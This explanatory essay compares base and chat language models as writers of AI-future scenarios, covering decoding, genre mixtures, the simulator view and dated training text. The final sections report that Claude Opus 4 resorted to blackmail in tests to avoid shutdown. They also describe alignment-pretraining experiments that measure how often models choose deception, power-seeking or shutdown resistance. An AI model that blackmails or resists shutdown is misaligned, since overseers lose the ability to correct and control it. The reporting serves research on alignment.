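# Base models and chat models as writers of AI futures

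## Two kinds of language model and how each one writes

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next in a document. It writes by choosing a piece based on those probabilities, adding it to the document, and repeating the process. Companies build these models in two main steps, and the model from each step writes differently. The first step, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If given half a recipe or half a court ruling, it continues the recipe or ruling. The second step, tuning (also called post-training), turns the base model into a chat model, which answers requests as an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on chat models, and most people have never used a base model.

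Base models and chat models can both write AI futures, meaning stories, planning scenarios, mock documents and forecasts about how AI and the world develop. The futures they write tend to differ, partly because the models work differently.

### Tokens and pretraining

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands, as Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why the output of AI systems varies from run to run. At each step the model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. A separate procedure called decoding then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

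Each choice is small, but the number of possible texts multiplies with every step. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 9.5 × 10<sup>93</sup> possible sequences of twenty tokens. An early word also affects every later choice, because the model computes all its later scores from a text that contains that word.

In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability it gives to each token that came next in the text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents this for a family of models whose every training stage is public. Those models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs and other text. The objective measures only how well the model predicts the text, so it doesn't favour a helpful continuation over an unhelpful one, or a hopeful one over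 a grim one.

Still, recent base models learn from more than raw web text. After the main pretraining run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on another 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for tuning. The distinction between base and chat models is therefore less sharp than the definitions suggest.

### The stages of tuning

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on tuning, gives both kinds of model the same unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline under a gambling law and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

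Three kinds of training usually account for the difference between those two answers. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It still learns by predicting the next token, as in pretraining, but only the tokens in the answer count toward the loss, not those in the request. Tülu 3 was trained on roughly a million such examples.

In the next stage, preference tuning, people or other models compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions serve as a reward that makes preferred answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a simpler method that trains on the pairs directly, without a second model. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style. Preference tuning also evaluates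 answers as a whole, while SFT works token by token, so a rater who dislikes a story's ending also marks down everything that led to it.

The newest stage of training is reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems and code. Developers now put a great deal of computing power into it. No program can check a story about AI in 2041, so if this training changes how models write such stories, it does so as a side effect.

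Tuning also reduces output diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ from each other. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares 13 versions of Olmo 3, from the base model to the finished ones, to find where in post-training the loss occurs.

A chat model, like a base model, continues a text. Software called the chat template wraps each message in special markers that give its role: "system" for standing instructions from whoever runs the service, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The wrapped text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces the marker that closes the turn. The tuning examples all have this format. In ordinary use, a chat model always continues the same kind of document, a conversation in which an assistant is about to reply, whereas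 a base model may be given any kind of document to continue.

### Decoding: temperature and top-p

A decoding procedure picks each token using the model's probabilities. The simplest procedure always picks the most likely token. Most services instead draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and offer settings that adjust the probabilities before the draw.

The best known is temperature. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the model's score for token *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of that token is

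$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one, so *p<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*). Dividing by a large *T* brings the scores closer together and flattens the probabilities, while dividing by a small *T* spreads the scores out.

Suppose the text so far reads "In 2041 an AI system runs the" and only four tokens can follow, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The sentence and tokens are invented, but the scores come from a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal about a customer-support system.

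| Setting | factory | warehouse | school | parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* = 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| *T* = 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| *T* = 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |
| *T* = 1, top-p = 0.9 | 0.649 | 0.206 | 0.145 | 0 |

At temperature 1, the future in which the AI system runs the parliament appears in about one in fifty draws. At 0.5 it almost never appears, and at 2 it appears in about one in thirteen. Temperature doesn't change how the four words are ranked by probability, so raising it can make an unlikely word more likely but not the most likely.

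The last row shows the other common setting, top-p. It sorts the tokens from most to least likely, keeps the shortest list whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. Here the first two words add up to only 0.839, so "school" is also kept. That brings the total to 0.981, and "parliament" is discarded.

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced this method, under the name nucleus sampling, to avoid two failures. Always following the highest probabilities produces text that lacks variety. Sampling from the full, untrimmed probabilities tends to produce incoherent text, because the vocabulary includes many thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together likely enough that one will eventually spoil a sentence. Most of these unlikely tokens are junk, but some, such as "parliament", are reasonable choices.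 Looser decoding, meaning a higher temperature or top-p, lets in more of both.

Sampling settings affect the output even for people who never change them. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists the default temperatures of four chat models: 1 for GPT-4o, 0.7 for Qwen2.5, 0.6 for Llama 3.1 and 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3. If someone asks all four for a scenario at these defaults, differences in how varied the answers are will partly reflect the temperatures.

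### One year, two prompts

Here is an invented pair, to show the difference in form. A base model receives the top of a newspaper page:

> THE PORT ANSEL COURIER
> Tuesday 12 March 2041
> Harbour board hands night tides to autopilot

It continues:

> The board voted 5–2 on Monday to let the system bring ships in between 10pm and 6am, over the objections of the pilots' union, which has not signed up a new member since 2036. "The insurers left us very little to vote on," said the chair, Joan Pettifer. The vote came nine days after the outage that put the *Corrie Lass* on the bar with eleven crew aboard. Two are still in hospital. Letters, page 6. Eel licences, page 7.

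A chat model receives the request "Write a scenario about AI in 2041" and answers, again in an invented text:

> **2041: A World in Partnership**
> By 2041, artificial intelligence touches every part of daily life. AI tutors give each child a personal education, and AI doctors catch diseases years before symptoms appear. The transition brought real challenges. Many workers had to retrain, and societies faced hard questions about privacy and fairness. But through thoughtful regulation and global cooperation, humanity learned to thrive alongside intelligent machines.

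The newspaper page is written as if in 2041, and it mentions bad news in passing before getting to the eel licences. The chat answer gives an outsider's overview of 2041, raising problems and resolving them within a paragraph.

This comparison makes the base model look too good, however. A real base model might just as well follow the headline with a subscription notice, or wander off topic as Llama did after George W. Bush. Some of the contrast also comes from the prompts and would remain if the models swapped them, because the newspaper page supplied a town, a date, a house style and a hint of trouble, while the request supplied only a topic.

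A prompt that suits one kind of model often works badly on the other. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, gave models the first 500 words of existing texts from many genres. Base models continued the text. Chat models tended to treat it as a task, summarising it, rating it or answering questions in it, until the researchers added an instruction to "continue the text in the same manner and style". In an example from Lambert, a base model given only a question about the French capital may reply with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because such questions often appear in lists. A bare request for a scenario about 2041 could likewise produce a second essay topic. Any comparison of the two kinds as writers of AI futures has to deal with this problem, and it's worth checking how each comparison did so.

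### Why people ask models for AI futures

Organisations have started to use chat models to help test their plans. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has experimented with AI-drafted scenarios for public-sector strategy meetings. *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, by Ramirez, Lang and colleagues, describes how the British arm of the insurer Unum explored whether AI would mostly displace jobs or create skilled ones, and how far the government would step in. Staff worked out the possible chains of events in a workshop. A model then turned the resulting scenarios into narratives of life in the UK in 2040, which executives used to look for weak points in their strategy. Because people had already chosen the futures, a model with a narrow range of ideas could do limited harm. But Ramirez and colleagues also recommend language models as brainstorming partners,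 and in that role a narrow model limits which futures the group considers, unless somebody in the room adds others.

Range matters because scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future without trying to forecast it, as Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) describe it in *Polyscene*. In the classic case, planners at the oil company Shell in the early 1970s considered one future in which producer states restricted supply and another in which growth continued. When the 1973 embargo came, Shell's leadership had already thought through the disruption. A set of scenarios works only if they differ in structure, so five variations on one expected future count as one scenario. For AI, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, urge planners to prepare for a range of futures and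 to resist anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". Chat models did the primary drafting of that report, under human direction and revision.

An early experiment shows how narrow a model's range can be. Kozachek (2023), in *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4*, had each model write 1,080 one-sentence scenarios about Europe. Asked about ecology in 2030, 2040 and 2050, GPT-3.5 gave the identical sentence about renewable hydrogen each time. GPT-4 varied the wording but still wrote about hydrogen. These are old models, and the topic was not AI. The sampling settings for GPT-3.5 were also restrictive, with a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.5. In the four-word example above, they would leave "factory" as the only possible word. These settings probably caused some of the repetition, which is a reason to check them before attributing it to the model.

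### Two claims

People who prefer base models for this work tend to rely on two claims. The first is that base models' AI futures differ more from each other than chat models' do, and that more of them go badly. In the course slides *What's With the Shoggoths?*, Lambert traces the underlying idea to *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the writer Janus. Janus argued that a base model is a simulator of its training text, which can produce many characters but is not itself any of them. The blogger Scott Alexander added in 2023 that if training punishes a model for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones, until "it only ever simulates one character", the helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Extending this argument from characters to futures is a guess that needs to be tested, though such an assistant does seem an unlikely narrator for a catastrophe.

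The other claim is that writers can recover the futures that tuning made rare by giving a base model a document to continue, loosening a chat model's decoding, or using the two models together. How far this works depends on what tuning does to unlikely futures. Lambert has described tuning as drawing out abilities that the base model already has, which would suggest that writers can still reach much of what tuning doesn't draw out. But Lambert expects this view to hold only for lighter tuning as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

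The four words illustrate the problem. Suppose tuning lowers the score of "parliament" from −1 to −6 and leaves the others alone. At temperature 1, its probability falls from about 2% to about 0.01%. Raising the temperature to 2 brings it back only to 0.7%, still below the base model's 2% at temperature 1, and in a real vocabulary it would also make many junk tokens more likely.

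## How a base model continues a text about the future

A base model continues a text about the future as it would any other text, using only what has been written so far. What comes next depends on what kind of document the text appears to be. For example, the words that follow "By 2041 the machines had" are likely to differ between a thriller and an annual report. Pretraining data mixes novels, press releases, court rulings and forum arguments, mostly without labels, so a model predicts better if it can work out from a few clues what type of document it is continuing, who wrote it and when.

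### From the prompt to the continuation

The invented page from the *Port Ansel Courier* has several such clues. The masthead and headline mark it as a local newspaper, which makes vote counts, short quotations and notices about eel licences more likely. They also imply that the writer is a reporter who knows the harbour board by name and writes for people who live nearby, so the article is unlikely to explain what an autopilot is. The date line sets when the reporter is writing, so events of 2036 belong in the past tense and a vote to automate the night tides is ordinary local business.

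The model also uses each token it adds to predict what comes next. Once the pilots' union has appeared in the story, a strike is more likely in the next paragraph than it was after the headline alone.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of how people might use such models safely, treats a prompt as an observation from which the model infers what sort of world would have produced it. The model also infers earlier events from later ones. If somebody digs up buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday. Similarly, the Port Ansel headline implies years of trials, insurance disputes and lost jobs that aren't in the prompt, and the model can use them in its continuation.

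A prompt gives the model only text, and text can't guarantee its own source. A masthead is decent evidence that a newspaper printed the page, but a novelist can type a masthead too. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a user might want the model to treat an article as one that really appeared on the *New York Times* website, and that this is hard to achieve by writing "New York Times" at the top.

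The implied author can even be a machine. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model with some tuning, the heading "The future of AI". At temperature zero, where the model always takes the likeliest token, it produced a bland essay on lost jobs and possible misuse that described the future as "both exciting and uncertain". To identify the implied author, the researchers added "This article was written by" after the essay, and the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words straight after the heading, with no essay, it continued with "Sophia". The essay itself may have suggested an AI author, or the appearance of such a line late in an article may have done so. The researchers note that the tuning may have biased this model towards calling itself an AI, so the case is only suggestive.

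### Genres as a mixture

A formula makes the role of document type precise. If *g* stands for a genre, then

$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{text} \mid g, \text{prompt})$$

The first factor is the probability that the prompt comes from genre *g*, and the second is the probability of a particular continuation if it does. The formula is the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities over separate cases, so it holds for any way of sorting documents into genres that don't overlap. The network doesn't need to contain a list of genres.

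Suppose the prompt is one sentence, "In 2041 the last human air traffic controller went home," and it could appear in only three genres. The numbers here are invented.

| Genre | Share of continuations that end badly | Weight, sentence alone | Weight, under a think-tank masthead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Company forecast | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| Policy report | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
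| **All genres** | | **0.51 end badly** | **0.345 end badly** |

With the sentence alone, the share of bad endings is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4, or 51%. Adding a think tank's masthead above the sentence lowers the share to 34.5%, even though the prompt contains no request for a happier story. The masthead changes the weights of the genres, while the share of bad endings within each genre stays the same.

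The weights change by Bayes' rule, which multiplies each genre's old weight by how often such a masthead appears in that genre, then rescales the results to add up to one. The weights in the table imply that the masthead is 35 times as likely to appear on a policy report as on a thriller, which seems plausible.

The masthead also changes the kind of bad ending, which a count of bad endings doesn't show. Thrillers supply 40 of every 51 bad endings without the masthead, while policy reports supply 28 of every 34.5 with it. Presumably, then, fewer of the endings with the masthead involve machines that kill people, and more involve regulators who acted too late.

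An early token can largely determine which genre a continuation follows, so each continuation is not a blend of half thriller and three-tenths company forecast. Suppose the masthead is absent and the first new sentence mentions a gun, which is ten times as common in thrillers as in the other two genres. The thriller's weight then rises from 0.5 to 0.91, and the chance of a bad ending rises to 75%. A user can therefore learn little about the mixture from one continuation and has to draw many from the same prompt.

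The example is simplified in at least one way, since a masthead can change the rates within a genre as well as the weights given to each genre. Thrillers that open with a think-tank report are a particular kind of thriller, so their rates may differ from those of thrillers in general. The real weights also depend on the training text, including how much of its writing about AI is dark.

Experiments on general web text show that a prefix can shift what a model writes. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain above its text for the first 90% of training and left the domains out for the rest. They sampled 4,096 short texts from the model with no prompt and another 4,096 after the prefix "en.wikipedia.org". A classifier rated the texts with the prefix as less toxic. The prefix also lowered the toxicity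 ratings for a model trained without the added domains, but by less.

The choice of address affected answers too. On a test of common-sense questions, the model trained with domains scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. For the ordinary model, addresses made up to suit each task raised the average score only from 55.7 to 55.8. A web address alone may give too little information to a model that hasn't learned to use it, which is a reason to give an ordinary base model more of the page.

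A heading can have a similar effect. Hubinger and colleagues gave text-davinci-003, another tuned model, the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it began by writing that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the title (ARC is the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit), the model instead wrote that the report presented a full solution and described what it would cover. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was the model's best attempt at a solution.

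### Simulators and multiverses

In the essay *Simulators*, Janus generalises from this behaviour by comparing a base model to the laws of physics, and a text to a situation that unfolds under those laws. Physics governs everything a student does in an exam, but a student's failure isn't a failure of physics. Likewise, the goals and opinions in a generated story belong to its simulacra, Janus's term for generated things such as a forecaster, villain or AI system. If a villain fails through overconfidence, the model hasn't failed, because overconfident villains often fail in stories.

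On this view, pretraining rewards realism, which can conflict with accuracy. If the prompt reads like the work of a poor forecaster, the realistic continuation is a poor forecast, even if the model has learned better information elsewhere. Janus also stresses that a page of text leaves out most of the situation that produced it. The model has to fill in the rest as it writes, and can do so differently each time.

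In Janus's simulator analogy, the model moves the text forward. It doesn't need to hold a copy of the world and step that forward hour by hour, though the word "simulator" can suggest this. Hubinger and colleagues go some way towards that stronger reading. They argue that a capable model must capture more than the author alone, because what people write depends on their surroundings. They expect it to represent the author's immediate surroundings in detail and distant things more roughly. If so, the *Port Ansel Courier* could be convincing about the harbour but vague about who runs the country, which would be a drawback for somebody who wanted a scenario about national AI policy.

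Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, start from the fact that running the same prompt several times produces texts that diverge. They call language models "multiverse generators" and give two reasons for the divergence. A prompt never describes the present completely, which they call interpretational multiplicity, and even a single, fully settled present could lead to many futures, which they call dynamic multiplicity.

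The Port Ansel story mentions an outage that put a boat on the bar. It doesn't give the cause, which could be a software fault, an attack or a mistake by the crew. Continuations that give different causes differ about something that has already happened, which is interpretational multiplicity. Two continuations can also start from the same present, with a software fault as the cause, and differ about what happens next, which is dynamic multiplicity. For example, the board might reverse its vote in one and extend the autopilot to the day tides in the other.

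The mixture formula also covers cases where the present is unclear, if *g* stands for the hidden cause instead of the genre. The prompt also leaves the genre unclear, so much of the variety in the air-traffic example is interpretational.

A vague prompt produces a varied set of AI futures to compare, but much of the variety may come from the model assuming a different present each time. Ten continuations could differ in country, technology and genre while showing little about how one situation might develop. Adding detail about the present removes some of that variety and still leaves the future open. For example, a planner who wants to know what could follow from a particular outage should state its cause in the prompt.

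The number of plausible continuations varies from point to point in a text. Reynolds and McDonell note that at some points a model puts more than 99% of the probability on a single token, and forcing a different one there produces nonsense. The useful places to branch are where the probability is spread over several tokens, which matters for branching interfaces such as the Loom.

### Written in 2041, or only dated 2041

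The account so far assumes that the date line places the reporter in 2041, and this is its weakest step. No pretraining corpus contains a page written in 2041, but a corpus may well contain pages dated later than they were written, such as novels, planning exercises and spoof front pages. The most likely explanation for a newspaper page dated 12 March 2041 may therefore be that somebody made it up in 2024.

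Hubinger and colleagues raise a general problem with how models continue a text dated in the future. A model might work out how the world could get to that date and then write what people would publish at that point, or it might write as someone today would when pretending to be in the future. Their best guess was that the models of the time mostly did the latter.

A future publication date could partly reverse the effect of a masthead. In the earlier example with three genres, 34.5% of continuations under the think-tank masthead ended badly. Suppose the prompt also carries a publication date of 2041, and such dates are eight times as common in thrillers as in either of the other genres. By Bayes' rule, the thriller's weight then rises from 0.05 to about 0.30, and the share of bad endings goes back up to 46%. The factor of eight is invented, like the other numbers, but the direction of the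 effect seems right if most pages with future dates are fiction.

Hubinger and colleagues had thin evidence. They noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the real present, even when explicitly told to write an authentic text from a later date. They also showed text-davinci-002 excerpts from newspaper articles under various dates and asked whether each was authentic. The model often called an article inauthentic when its date fell after 2022, although it had accepted the same article under an earlier date. This happened even with articles that had no obvious connection to a particular year.

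The results were inconsistent, however. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same article as authentic when it was dated 2100. It also accepted a story about Democrats' success in the midterm elections in odd-numbered years, when there are no midterms, and one about snow in New York in July. Because it missed these errors, its answers about 2050 are hard to interpret. Hubinger and colleagues say they only "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They removed an earlier example, in which a future date appeared to change a model's answer, because further checks left them unsure that the effect was real. These were also tuned models, so the results may not carry over to base models.

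*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gives firmer evidence on the narrower question of which year a base model treats as the present. The researchers gave 13 base models the words "In [year] there" and looked at the next verb. For early years, "was" and "were" are more likely, and for late years, "is", "are" and "will" are. The year at which the balance flips, taken as the model's implicit current year, was on average within about ten months of the end of its training data.

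The year a base model states outright is much less stable. With prompts such as "Story: The year is", the base version of OLMo 2 1B gave years that averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across prompts. After SFT, whenever the model gave a year, it gave 2023. This fits the mixture picture, since a story can be set in any year, but someone who asks an assistant what year it is wants the current one.

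van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move the current year by putting a sentence such as "The current year is 2041" in the system prompt. They did this with tuned models only. A version of OLMo 2 1B trained to use such sentences duly gave the year as 2041, but its verbs still flipped at 2024. Over 351 target years between 1900 and 2250, the stated year matched the target 94.6% of the time and the verbs matched 1.7% of the time.

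Some larger models did better. Qwen3.5-27B matched its verb tenses to the right year for 53.3% of targets, while every other model stayed below 40%. A full newspaper page might shift the tenses more than one sentence can, and tense is only a small part of writing about the future. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect if a model can write 2041 on a page but in many ways still writes as if it were the time when its training text ended.

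Someone who has only an ordinary base model can add evidence that a document is genuine. For a supposed textbook from the future, Hubinger and colleagues suggest including technical reviews, reports from reliable outlets, and signs that it wasn't first published on April Fools' Day. But if the evidence becomes too improbable, the likeliest explanation may be that somebody wrote it all as a prompt for a language model, and the model would then naturally continue by writing more of the prompt.

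They are also unsure that anyone should want a model that actually predicts future documents. An exceptionally strong chess game in 1990 was probably played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a machine. Similarly, AI systems may write much of the most impressive text of 2041, and a model that predicted that text faithfully would imitate those systems, including any with harmful aims.

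### Training on ordered or dated text

Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless think that developers could probably train models to write about the real future, and propose two ways to do it. One is to present the training text in order of date, so that the model always predicts documents newer than those it has already seen. They acknowledge that each document is usually only slightly newer than the last, so training would rarely require the model to predict text from fifteen years ahead.

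The other approach is to label the training text with its date and web address. A user could then ask for a page dated 2041 from a reliable site. Developers would have to keep false labels out of the training data, or the model could learn that a label with a future date is probably fake. False labels in later prompts should do no harm if the model has learned to predict only its training data.

Researchers have since tested parts of both ideas, mostly for other purposes. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) trained two 6-billion-parameter models, each on 2.5 trillion tokens of web text. One was trained on text from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, and the other on text from 2020 to 2024 in shuffled order. The two scored about the same on general language tests. On more than 7,000 questions about facts that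 change, such as who coached a basketball team in a given year, the ordered model had more up-to-date knowledge and matched facts to years more precisely. The shuffled model did best on older facts.

The two models trained on different spans of years, so order may not explain the whole difference. More importantly for AI futures, the questions are about years that the training text covers. Facts such as who coached a team in 2024 help a model that has to start from the present, but they don't train it to write about 2041.

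Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, found a possible conflict between the two remedies. They trained small models on invented biographies of at least 25,000 people whose jobs and cities changed between 2000 and 2024. In some versions, each record began with its year. Models that saw these records in shuffled order answered well for every year tested, while those that saw them in date order knew the latest records but did badly on other years. The year at the start of each record had little effect on the date-order models' predictions.

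They explain this with a short piece of information theory. Let *I* be the fact in question, such as one person's employer, *Y* the year and *V* the answer. The most that a model can reduce its loss by using the year is

$$R = \mathrm{MI}(V; Y \mid I)$$

*R* is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the year reveals about the answer once the fact in question is specified. In ordered training, records that are close together nearly always agree, because few people change jobs from one record to the next. *R* is therefore close to zero, and training does little to make the model use the year. In shuffled training, a person's employers in 2004 and 2019 can appear close together, and only the year distinguishes them.

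If real text behaves the same way, a developer who sorts the corpus by date could weaken the date labels that a user would later set to 2041. Real text may not behave this way, because web pages from any one year discuss many other years, unlike the invented biographies, and the ordered model that Fabre and colleagues trained was good at matching facts to years. Somebody should check for this possible conflict at scale before combining the remedies.

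Tests of labels on web text have mostly used web addresses as the labels. Gao and colleagues used them to match an ordinary model's average score with a third less training data. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found a benefit only with longer prompts, such as those with five worked examples, and the benefit disappeared when the labels also included a quality score. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, based on experiments with artificial grammars. Training with labels improved results when the prompt was long enough to reveal the hidden type of text, but worsened them when it was too short. A model trained this way could therefore do worse than an ordinary one at continuing a single unlabelled sentence about 2041.

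The dated biographies come closer to the proposal. The shuffled models there did learn to use a year label, but Zhao and Zhu tested them only on years inside the training range. For AI futures, the relevant case is a label for a year that never occurred in training, which is harder.

Models with strict cutoffs would allow a more direct test. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on text up to the end of its year. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose training continues year by year, with a version saved for each year from 1999 to 2024. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) add instruction tuning, so that researchers can ask prediction questions of a model whose training text doesn't include the answers.

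A researcher could give the 2013 model the top of a newspaper page dated 2019 and compare its continuations with real newspapers from 2019 and with stories written in 2013 about 2019. If the continuations looked more like the stories, that would support the guess about pretending. The main obstacle is the models' size. The tuned yearly models listed in *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) have only about 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters, and a model that small might write an unconvincing newspaper for any year, including 2013.

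## What the training text contributes: dark AI stories and assistant prose

The AI futures a base model writes depend on what people had written about AI when the developer collected the training text, and much of that writing is about AI going wrong. In recent years, a growing share of the text has also come from chat models, which usually write in a calm, helpful style. The same base model may therefore describe a machine uprising in one continuation and write in the style of a customer-service assistant in the next.

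### Why writing about AI leans dark

Fiction needs something to go wrong, so a novel about a harbour autopilot that works perfectly for thirty years would be hard to sell. Nonfiction also tends to focus on failures, but for other reasons. Journalists report outages and skip the normal operation before them, and safety researchers write about AI systems that deceive people because they want to prevent such deception. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) note in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining text about AI ranges from portrayals of fictional characters to technical papers on scheming systems.

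A model trained on this writing could write many stories about AI disasters even if few people expect one, because people who write more contribute more of the training text. Suppose 100 people have a view about AI in 2041. Ten expect a catastrophe and write twenty pages each about it, while the other ninety write one page each. Catastrophe then takes up 200 of the 290 pages, or 69%, although only 10% of the people expect it. This made-up example leaves out everyone who has a view but never writes it down.

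Developers change the balance again when they select the text. For the web text in Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues gave much more weight to topics such as science and software, rated pages with a quality classifier and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In one example of their method, the worst-rated 40% of the text is dropped and the top 5% appears seven times. Suppose ten of the ninety calmer pages appeared seven times each and every other page appeared once. The share of catastrophe would fall from 69% to 57%, even though people's opinions about AI had not changed. The developers chose these weights to improve test results and had no reason to preserve the balance of public opinion. The number of bad endings a base model writes is therefore poor evidence of what people expect.

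At least one developer thinks that dark text about AI also affects how finished chat models act. In tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026), the company now attributes this mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Anthropic made this diagnosis after the fact, and the model's training had many other parts. A better test is to change the text about AI, keep the rest of the training as similar as possible, and compare how the resulting models behave.

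### Four models trained on different text about AI

Tice and colleagues ran this test with models of 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained each one on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of selected text. The four versions differed in what this text contained about AI:

- The first had ordinary data, with whatever people had written about AI.
- For the second, a blocklist removed most text about AI, and other documents from the same collection filled the gap.
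- The third had ordinary data plus documents about misaligned AI systems, which deceive people, seek power or resist being shut down. These made up about 1% of the training text.
- The fourth had ordinary data plus a similar amount of text about AI systems that face the same temptations and behave well.

Other language models wrote the added documents in the form of research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

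The blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, but this doesn't measure how much of the web is gloomy about AI. The researchers wanted to miss as little as possible, so they accepted many false positives. The blocklist removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or HAL 9000, or that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". It caught, for example, a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

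The researchers then asked 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one aligned and one misaligned. In one question, based on the scenario *AI 2027*, an AI system is designing its successor. It can make the successor faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the designing system's values. The prompts for the base models began by telling the model that it was an AI. The added documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

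The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. Both columns for tuned models use the article questions.

| Text about AI | Base model, articles | Base model, textbooks | Tuned, no system prompt | Tuned, "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Mostly removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Aligned AI added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |

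A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the ordinary base model's 45% doesn't show a strong pull towards misbehaviour. The differences between the models are more informative. Removing text about AI lowered the figure to 31%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI while keeping all the ordinary dark text lowered it to 9%. Tice and colleagues point out that the added documents often show an AI system considering the bad option and rejecting it, whereas the filtered model had seen little about AI systems in such situations.

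Position bias may explain part of the gap between 45% and 31%. The ordinary model had the strongest tendency to favour an option because of its position, and since the researchers asked every question in both orders, this tendency pushes its score towards 50%. It probably doesn't explain the whole gap. If habit led a model with a true rate of 31% to pick the first option 60% of the time, its score would rise only to about 35%. The ordinary model also started from a checkpoint pretrained in an earlier project, and the researchers trained each version only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

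Timing mattered a great deal for the base models. In further versions, the researchers added the documents only at the end, as half of an extra billion tokens of training. This used about a tenth as much added text, yet the misaligned documents raised the rate on article questions to 74%, and the aligned ones lowered it to 1%.

All the models then went through the same tuning, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO. The differences between them shrank but didn't disappear. The model that had seen misaligned AI throughout pretraining now chose the misaligned action 27% of the time, against 35% for the ordinary model. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for tuning to target. When the misaligned documents came late, the tuned models still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time. Tuning therefore doesn't simply erase what the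 pretraining text taught a model about AI, though none of these models had the heavy reinforcement learning that developers now use.

The word "AI" in a prompt may trigger some of the associations a model learned from this text. Telling the tuned ordinary model "You are an AI assistant" raised its rate from 35% to 41%, while the filtered model's rate stayed at 31%.

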